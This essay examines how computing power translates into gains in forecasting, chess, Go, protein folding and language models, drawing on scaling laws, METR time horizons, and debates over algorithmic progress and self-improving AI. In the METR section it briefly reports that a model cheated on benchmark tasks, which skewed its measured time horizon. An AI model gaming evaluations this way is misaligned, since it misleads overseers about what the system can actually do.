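For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, the first method gave similar gains of 0.30 to 0.36 degrees and explained 73 to 92 per cent of the variation. In chess, a program with ten times the computing power would have an advantage of 242 Elo points over the same program on the slower computer, which corresponds to an expected score of about 80 per cent.

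The returns look much smaller per unit of computing power than per tenfold rise. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. The exponent was 0.05 for both chess and Go, which means that a tenfold rise in computing power multiplies measured performance by 1.12. In the studies of national economies that they cite, the exponent for physical capital, such as buildings and machines, is 0.25 to 0.4. Computing power mattered as much as it did in these fields because it grew so fast, by an estimated 38 to 145 per cent a year.

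The power laws fitted about as well as the logarithms did. In Go, the power law accounted for 63 per cent of the variation and the logarithm for 49 per cent, while in chess the power law accounted for 80 per cent and the logarithm for 88 per cent. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the power law is fitted to the logarithm of the score and the logarithmic form to the score itself. The data give little indication of which form is correct, although the two lead to quite different predictions.

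### Working through the weather forecasts

NOAA's average error for temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, a gain of 2.8 degrees. Its computing power grew by 48.2 per cent a year. Over those 45 years that compounds to 1.482^45, or about fifty million, which is the same as 7.7 tenfold rises. At a third of a degree each, they predict a gain of about 2.5 degrees, nearly all of the improvement that occurred. (The study's regression table puts the growth at 51.3 per cent a year, which raises the predicted gain to 2.7 degrees.)

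Computing power grew 48.2 per cent a year, so each tenfold rise took almost six years and the gain averaged only 0.06 degrees a year. An improvement of a hundredth of a degree took tens of millions of times as much additional computing power in 2017 as in 1972.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the same forecasts, in which each tenfold rise in computing power cuts the remaining error by 8 per cent. Over 7.7 tenfold rises, it predicts a fall from 5.8 to 3.1 degrees, which matches the record as well as the logarithm does. After another fifty-million-fold increase, the error would be about 0.5 degrees under the logarithmic trend and 1.6 degrees under the power law. The logarithmic trend cannot continue indefinitely, because it would reach an error of zero after nine more tenfold rises. Even the power law may be optimistic, since small errors in measuring today's weather grow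 as a forecast runs forward, and more computing power cannot supply missing measurements.

The close match between 2.5 and 2.8 degrees is also weak evidence of how much computing power contributed. The slope came from the same data, and NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in its logarithm. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades would have fitted nearly as well. Satellites and other instruments supplied more observations, and meteorologists found better ways to combine them and better equations for the model. The regression's estimate for computing power includes the effects of these improvements to the extent that they advanced together with it.

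Using changes between observations removes that shared trend and lowers the estimated gain to 0.21 degrees per tenfold rise in computing power. By that estimate, computing power accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.8 degrees. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the same method shows no statistically significant effect. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is strict because it counts only immediate effects, and forecasters may need years to make full use of a new supercomputer. The true figure could therefore lie anywhere between 1.6 and 2.5 degrees.

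### How far the other estimates hold

The chess estimate is the most sensitive to the choice of method. When Thompson and colleagues used changes between observations, it fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained almost none of the variation. Differences between the programs probably outweighed the effect of hardware. Deep Blue's designers had expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed when they planned the machine, which supports the higher figure. However, the chess data measure computing power in positions examined per second, so they understate the computing power used by programs that do more work on each position.

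Go programs with similar hardware can differ widely in strength. A typical program in the data was about 396 Elo points away from the fitted line. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that is equivalent to a 40-fold difference in computing power.

In oil exploration, Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies but ended up with only BP. They dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its records contained implausible jumps, with success rates of 0 per cent in some years and 100 per cent in others. BP's estimated 43-point gain in success rate from a tenfold increase in computing power also depends on a correction for the fact that the easiest oil had already gone, which they estimated to reduce the success rate by 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew by about 70 per cent a year, which at their slope would raise the success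 rate by about 10 points annually. Because these two large, opposing trends ran side by side for years, a modest error in the estimate of either would change the estimate of the other. No company could repeat a 43-point gain more than twice before reaching 100 per cent.

Protein folding has the least data of these fields. Out of about 200 papers, Thompson and colleagues found only five that reported enough to estimate computing power. Two of the five programs were Google DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, and the researchers had to guess AlphaFold's computing power from that of another program. Five points can lie close to a line by luck, and programs that used more computing power also tended to be newer and better designed.

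To get around this, they looked at Rosetta@home, a project that runs one protein-folding program on thousands of volunteers' computers. The software stayed the same and only the amount of computation changed. Their regression shows gains of 0.3 points per tenfold rise in computation on the hardest proteins, 0.8 on those of middling difficulty and 0.6 on the easiest. (The text of the study gives 3, 8 and 6 per cent, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The gain on the hardest proteins is less than a twentieth of the 6.7 points that Thompson and colleagues found when they compared different programs. Rosetta@home may have had little left to gain from more computation, but the contrast suggests that most of the 6.7 points came from better methods.

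Thompson and colleagues argue for causation using evidence from outside their regressions. They argue that engineers in these fields have already done the relevant experiments. NOAA, for example, can test whether a computer twice as fast would improve a forecast by letting a calculation with a one-hour limit run for two hours, and it uses such tests when it applies for funds. They also argue that owners would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines without good evidence that they worked. They concede that this argument is less convincing for chess after 1997, when spending fell.

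Both arguments give good reason to believe that more computing power improves results, but they don't establish by how much, because a slope from fifty years of history combines faster machines with everything designers learned during those years. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, describing their estimates as including the changes in algorithms needed to use new hardware. On that reading, a field gained 242 Elo points or a third of a degree from a tenfold increase in computing power together with its researchers' adaptation to that increase. Someone who runs last year's program on a faster computer may gain much less.

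### Gains from better algorithms

Running a modern chess program on an old computer tests what software can do without faster hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the astronomer Michael Hippke, who estimated that a modern program running on a 486-DX4, an ordinary 100 MHz processor from 1994, would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue used 480 specialised chess processors when it beat Kasparov, then the champion, in 1997.

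A 100 MHz 486 has 100 million cycles per second, half the number of positions that Deep Blue examined in that time. If each position took 1,000 cycles, the 486 would examine 100,000 positions per second, or 2,000 times fewer. At 242 Elo points per tenfold rise in computing power, hardware 2,000 times faster would add about 800 points, so the improvement in software was worth roughly as much. Hippke also found that old programs play much better on modern hardware. Either kind of progress could therefore have raised chess ratings a lot, and the 88 per cent that the regression assigns to computing power does not mean that algorithms contributed only 12 per cent.

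Better algorithms have contributed even more in some other fields. A 2010 report to the US president popularized an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem in linear programming, the mathematics of making the best use of limited resources, would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Of this roughly 43-million-fold speedup, faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. For practical 3-SAT problems and their relatives, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared new programs on twenty-year-old computers with twenty-year-old programs on new computers, and concluded in 2020 that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

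New algorithms do not always bring practical gains. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Williams, using a key idea from an Anthropic model, published faster methods for two classic problems. The first, 3SUM, is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had conjectured for decades that no method could do much better than n² steps for a list of n numbers, and Aaronson gives the new figure as n^1.9992. For a billion numbers this reduces the number of steps by 1.6 per cent, and even slightly more work per step would cancel the gain. The second problem is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the results that OpenAI released the same week, but he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas behind them.

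Better algorithms and more computing power often depend on each other. Go programs improved sharply after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many random continuations and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. The method benefited from extra hardware, and within two years the developers of one such program, MoGo, were running it on supercomputers. That progress can't sensibly be divided between the algorithm and the hardware, because the new search method made the supercomputers worth using.

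Learned models have changed the relation between computing power and results more drastically in protein folding and weather forecasting. A conventional simulation calculates its answer from physical or statistical rules each time it runs. A learned model is first trained on many past examples and can then produce each new answer with comparatively little computation. AlphaFold 2, which learned from protein structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory, reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 in the 2020 round of the protein-folding competition. The older Rosetta program gained 0.3 points per tenfold rise in computing power, so no conceivable increase would have taken it to that level on hard proteins.

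In weather forecasting, learned models entered routine service in 2025. In February of that year the European Centre began running one, called AIFS, alongside its physics-based model. The Centre reported that AIFS was up to 20 per cent more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. NOAA followed in December with a learned global model, AIGFS, and reported that a 16-day forecast took 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of its conventional model. NOAA found that the new model's forecasts were better in many respects, though it was worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones. Under the historical relation between computing power and accuracy, a cut of that size, equal to 2.5 tenfold reductions, would have added about 0.8 degrees to the error of a three-day forecast and undone more than a quarter of the progress since 1972.

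These savings leave out the computation that went into the models beforehand. Both agencies' models learned from decades of past weather that supercomputers had reconstructed with conventional, physics-based simulations, and they still start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that the conventional systems prepare. Training also takes a lot of computation, although forecasters can spread it over every forecast they make afterwards. For a learned model, ten times the computing power can mean a longer training run, a larger model or more forecasts from the same one. The slope measured over 45 years of NOAA's physics-based supercomputers is a poor guide to the return on any of these.

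## How language models improve with computation

A language model learns from text much as the new forecasting models learn from past weather. Its developers can use extra computing power to train a larger model, to train on more text, or to do more computation each time the model answers. Researchers have measured the returns from the first two over a wider range than almost any others in computing, and the results are very regular. But they measured how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to what it can do for its users.

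### Counting the operations

A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The calculation uses the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. Training adds a second pass that works out how to change each parameter, and this takes about 4 FLOP more. For N parameters and D tokens of text, training compute is therefore about

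C = 6ND

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The M6 laptop's graphics processor would take about 1,900 years to do this at its peak speed. Answering takes only the first 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from GPT-3 took about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP, and training used as much compute as 900 million such answers. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used.

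### The scaling laws

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. For each token in a text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14 per cent.

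Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.050. They also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. For the next two years, the leading laboratories built very large models and trained them on relatively little text.

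Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used similar training compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song (2024) later traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model.

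Hoffmann's team also fitted an equation with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no model can always predict a writer's next word. The other two terms make up the reducible error. If a developer divides compute, C, between N and D in the best proportion, the reducible error falls as C^−b, where b = αβ/(α + β).

This equation needed correcting too. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Their new fit gave α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, so b is 0.178. Reducible error therefore falls in proportion to compute^−0.178, and halving it takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, times as much compute.

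| Fit | What falls by half | Exponent | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | The whole loss, with no floor | 0.050 | About 1 million |
| Hoffmann, 2022 | Loss above a floor of 1.69 | 0.154 | About 90 |
| Besiroglu, 2024 | Loss above a floor of 1.82 | 0.178 | About 49 |

For a model the size of Chinchilla, the corrected equation gives a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Using 49 times the compute would cut the loss by 4 per cent, to about 1.90. The typical probability of the right token would rise from 13.9 to 15.0 per cent.

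Developers no longer keep to 20 tokens per parameter, because that ratio minimises only the computation used in training, and a smaller model uses less computation each time it answers. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Prediction error is still used to measure progress. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models, which is e raised to the loss, had improved over the years, and proposed perplexity as a way to track the pace of AI.

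### How a small fall in loss can change what a model does

A 4 per cent fall in loss can accompany a large improvement on a particular task. The loss is an average over every token, and predicting most tokens requires only spelling, grammar and common phrases. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045, which is about a quarter of one per cent of the total.

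Small gains in accuracy also compound over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and every one must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it finishes 90 per cent. This is a simplification, since a model that detects its mistakes can correct them.

Neither example shows how to calculate ability from loss. Two models with the same loss may have learned different things, and later training can change how a model uses what it has learned. To find out how another tenfold increase in compute would affect ability, researchers have to test the models on tasks.

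### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, typically saturate within one to three years, after which they can't distinguish one strong model from another. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch, into a single scale. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores, assuming that a score follows an S-shaped curve as the model's ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models tested on both. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

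Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best scores rose linearly for both ordinary and reasoning models, but at different rates. The best score among ordinary models rose by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. Their best score rose by 14 points a year after the first ones appeared in September 2024. The highest score in the data was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

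Scores that rise linearly over time while compute grows exponentially look like the logarithmic relation found in chess and weather forecasting. But methods were improving over the same years, and Epoch AI has little information on the training compute of recent closed models, so we cannot separate the effects of compute and better methods using the frontier trend. Families of open models give a cleaner comparison, because their developers used nearly the same recipe at several sizes. In Epoch AI's table, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores 98.4 and the 70-billion version 113.6. Both were trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the larger model used ten times the compute and scored 15 points higher. The 405-billion version of Llama 3.1 used about 50 times the compute of the 8-billion version and scored 13.6 points higher, a gain of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

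These slopes are rough. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scores slightly below the 13-billion one, and most of the intervals span ten points or more. If the slopes held at the frontier and compute grew fourfold a year, compute alone would add 5 to 9 points a year, enough to account for the earlier trend of 6 points but not the later one of 14.

### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR measures capability in a unit that is easier to picture, the length of a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, since models usually finish the tasks much faster than people.

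METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each model six tries at every task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the time humans took. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A task must be a single piece of work that no one could easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task. The measure therefore excludes the work that parallel computing helps most.

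Estimated time horizons have grown exponentially. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated them using 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. It was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

By then, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In June, cheating also made it hard to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, it was about 11 hours if METR counted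 runs with cheating as failures, 71 if it left them out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these three estimates robust.

In November 2026, METR published a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to figures from The Information, repeated in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year.

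The models did worse on the tasks in the new set that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics had already questioned how much the horizon means. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. A simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), shows how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. It assumes that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. Success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50 per cent horizon.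 An agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on those under 35 minutes. Real failures are less random than Ord's model assumes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks an agent is good at can therefore rely on it for longer work than the formula suggests.

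Nathan Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are artificial and that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its testers lack background knowledge, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

There is now some evidence from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of around three hours, less than a tenth of the working week that METR's tasks give for the best models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), concludes from data like these that the benchmark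 overstates both real-world ability and its rate of growth. He is right about the level of ability, but the evidence on growth is more mixed, because doubling the success rate on such tasks in seven months is still fast.

### Where the gains come from

Citing Epoch AI, Ord estimates in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that each year training compute quadruples and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these changes have the same effect as increasing compute about 12-fold each year with unchanged methods. Algorithms supply about 40 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

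Better hardware accounts for only part of the fourfold growth. At the rate Coyle and Hampton found for graphics processors after 2015, a fixed budget bought about 20% more computing each year. Chips designed for AI have probably improved faster, partly by using less precise numbers. Most of the growth still had to come from larger budgets, longer training runs and more chips, and the extra chips helped only to the extent that developers could keep them all running on one model.

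The figure for algorithms is less certain. It is based on work by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months. Their range of 5 to 14 months means that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The estimate also includes the effect of better data, because the method attributes to algorithms any improvement that compute and the amount of text do not explain.

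The NanoGPT speedrun gives a more direct measurement. In this public competition, volunteers try to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps. Over roughly two years, training became between five and six times faster each year. Some of the steps made the chips work more efficiently without reducing the number of operations, and changes that help a small model may not help a large one.

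Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some advances help mainly at large scale. The innovations they tested individually on small models explained less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's estimate implies. Most of the gap closed when they allowed for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, because its advantage over the older design grew with compute. A single annual rate of algorithmic progress is therefore misleading, since the same ideas would have helped much less on small models.

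After 2024 the main change was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that that year's gains had come "largely without the need for larger training runs". Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress on several measures of ability had sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived, but cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to check might not show the same acceleration.

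Reinforcement learning also changes how much computation a model uses when it answers. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, argues that most of the benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer chains of thought, and that the improvement for answers of a fixed length is too small to drive progress. If so, much of the apparent gain from better training requires extra computation for every answer. A chain of 20,000 tokens takes at least 20 times the compute of a 1,000-token answer, and running many attempts or a team of agents multiplies the computation again. As with tree search in Go, it makes little sense to divide the gains between training and the computation used to answer, because the training helps mainly by making long chains useful.

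Marcus gives more of the credit to the tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code. METR's tests include such tools, so its time horizon measures the model and tools together. No estimate yet separates their contributions.

The most recent evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up, and it attributed about 80 per cent of it to the company's use of AI in its own research. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought a burst of hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have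 started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for so long.

That finding concerns why progress sped up, and a steady fourfold annual growth in compute could still have supplied much of the progress in both periods. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the 80 per cent. Robin Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias, 2026) lists other readings, including a one-time jump, training aimed at the benchmarks, and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. With that shift, total compute would keep growing at the old rate, but more of it would go to the tasks that the tests measure.

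### Ord's case that the returns are poor

Laboratories treated the scaling laws as a reason to build bigger models, but Ord, in an essay for Forethought, interprets the same curves as evidence of very poor returns. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. Under Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, the compute required then rises as the twentieth power of accuracy. The corresponding power is about 11 for data and 13 for parameters. By comparison, the algorithms that computer scientists call practical rarely have powers above 3.

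The same pattern appears in tests of ability. OpenAI's chart for o1, one of its first reasoning models, plots accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises in a straight line with the compute used for both training and answering, so the returns are logarithmic, which Ord notes is typical of brute-force methods. He also observes that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, and that people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources in most other areas of life. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the law as "a pretty bad scaling relationship", in which each halving of the error takes a million times more compute.

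The estimate that halving the loss takes a million times as much compute comes from Kaplan's fit, which assumes the loss can fall all the way to zero. But a large part of the loss reflects the unpredictability of what people write, and no model could remove it. Halving the part that a model can reduce takes 49 times as much compute, according to the corrected fit. With compute growing fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years and a 49-fold increase takes less than three. A fixed minimum loss would also make Hoffmann's curve bend away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, even if the reducible loss followed a steady power law. Ord takes this bend as a sign of even worse scaling, which is true of the total loss but not necessarily of the reducible part.

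His broader point still holds after the correction, because with an exponent of 0.178, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible error. His claim that algorithmic progress shifts the curve without changing its shape is more doubtful, since Gundlach's team found that the transformer also improved the exponent.

Ord accepts the usual reply that models have improved enormously anyway. He writes that progress has been impressive over time, though not per unit of resources. The spending could still be rational, he argues, because there was a lot of room to increase budgets and a model's commercial value may rise much faster than its test scores. For example, a system that could do half of all human work would repay a very large training bill.

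Observed progress counts more strongly against the forecast he made in October 2025. He argued that larger pretraining runs had stalled, that reinforcement learning scaled badly, and that compute would therefore bring less progress than many people expected, with more of that progress coming from longer answers. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.3 at that point to 162.5 eight months later, somewhat faster than the 14-point trend, so the overall slowdown had not arrived. But he may still be right about where the gains came from, because the index doesn't record how much computation the newer models used per answer.

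### Forecasts that were too low

Most forecasters also underestimated AI progress, and by a larger margin. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July.

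Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, predicted that by the end of 2026 models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Models reached 94 per cent by September.

Percentage scores are hard to extrapolate because they change slowly near 0 and 100 and quickly in between. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best models rose from about 10 per cent at the start of 2025 to about 25 per cent in October. Continuing that rise in a straight line gives 43 per cent by September 2026. Extrapolating the odds of success, which had tripled from 1:9 to 1:3, allows for the uneven pace and gives about 56 per cent. Both figures exceed Todd's forecast, so part of his error probably came from being too cautious about the existing trend. But both are far below 94 per cent, so progress on these problems also became much faster, a change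 that forecasters had little chance of predicting from the earlier scores.

The result provides little evidence about the effect of hardware, because between the two dates developers also changed the training, the length of the models' reasoning and the tools available to them. Isolating the effect of compute would require comparing a model from September 2026 with one trained by the same methods but with the compute of a year earlier, using the same test and the same allowance for answering. Without that comparison, a forecaster who predicted the growth of compute exactly could still have missed the FrontierMath score by 62 points.

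## How the choice of scale changes the answer, and what it means for self-improving AI

Extrapolating FrontierMath scores as odds gives a higher forecast than extrapolating the same scores as percentages. The discrepancy is larger in chess, where one way of scoring the best programs shows decades of linear progress and another, which fits the same games equally well, shows exponential progress. The difference matters outside chess because it is part of an argument about whether AI systems that design their own successors would improve explosively.

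### Elo ratings and their exponential

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued for linear progress in a series of posts on Princeton's CITP blog in January 2018. He plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards and got a nearly straight line, rising about 50 points a year, even though hardware and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially over the same period. Felten found it very plausible that designing better machines would show similar diminishing returns.

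Longer records look much the same. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) cites ratings that rose from about 1,500 for MacHack in the mid-1960s to 3,200 for Deep Rybka 3 in 2011, or about 38 points a year. It also reports that searching one turn deeper adds about 200 points. A fixed gain per turn like this makes ratings rise with the logarithm of computing power.

Some readers objected that Felten's line was straight only because of the scale he had chosen. Under the Elo system, a player who is d points ahead should score, on average,

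1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten described an alternative, ExpElo, which exponentiates the ratings and predicts results from their ratio. If a player's strength is 10^(rating/400), then a player of strength S should score S/(S + T) against an opponent of strength T. The 100-point lead becomes a strength ratio of 1.78, and the prediction is still 64 per cent.

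Thompson and colleagues estimated that a tenfold rise in computing power adds 242 Elo points, which is about 73 points per doubling (242 × log₁₀ 2). A program should therefore score about 60 per cent against a copy of itself on a computer half as fast.

| Computing power | Elo gain | Strength | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| × 2 | 73 | 1.5 | 60% |
| × 10 | 242 | 4 | 80% |
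| × 100 | 484 | 16 | 94% |
| × 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |

Each row describes one set of games in three ways. With exponentially growing computing power, the rating rises in a straight line, the strength grows exponentially and the score flattens out below 100 per cent. More chess results could not show which of these three curves is the true shape of progress.

Exponentiating Elo doesn't make the returns proportional, however. Ten times the computing power brings only four times the strength, a power law with an exponent of 0.6. Felten's 50 Elo points a year amount to a 33 per cent annual gain in strength, while hardware, by his rule of thumb, grew by 60 per cent a year.

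A different base for the exponential would remove even that gap. If 242 points count as a factor of ten, strength is proportional to computing power by definition. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used a scale of this kind for the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production*. They converted a rating difference of d points into a gain in software efficiency of e^(d/143), based on how Stockfish's rating rises with speed, so 100 points counted as a doubling. This scale is sensible for measuring how much hardware a better program replaces, but it can't test whether chess ability rises in proportion to hardware.

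Felten replied that Elo was the natural scale because chess officials had adopted it for human players long before the debate about AI. The US Chess Federation, which adopted Elo in 1960, divides players into classes 200 points wide. These classes show that 200 points is a useful step for sorting people, but the federation wasn't trying to measure how much more a stronger player could accomplish. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, regards strength as the more fundamental quantity and Elo as its logarithm, so an appeal to the natural scale can support either side.

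Another reader argued that one can only rank players, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess". The reader's point goes slightly too far, because match results also show how often one player beats another. But those results fit a scale of differences and a scale of ratios equally well, so they aren't enough to establish Felten's claim of linear progress.

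### Choosing a unit for a purpose

Felten thought that many other tasks had a natural measure, the error rate. It is easy to interpret and is the right unit when every mistake has a known cost. But if a system's error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, its accuracy rises by only a tenth, from 90 to 99 per cent, while the average time between its mistakes becomes ten times as long. The number of errors matters to a bank that pays for each misread cheque, but a factory manager who wants to leave a machine unattended is more concerned with the time between them.

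Ratings are most useful when no fixed test would stay hard enough. They let us compare players who have never met, and the scale has no upper limit, so ratings can keep rising as players improve. But the zero point is arbitrary, so a rating of 3,000 doesn't mean twice the ability of 1,500.

METR's time horizon measures AI systems by task length, which helps people decide which jobs to give them. Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures. It could rise to infinity if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, but that system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

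Economic value is the best measure for deciding whether to pay for another tenfold increase in compute, but it is also the hardest to extrapolate, because it depends on prices, competitors and what people can do with the result.

### Thresholds and ceilings

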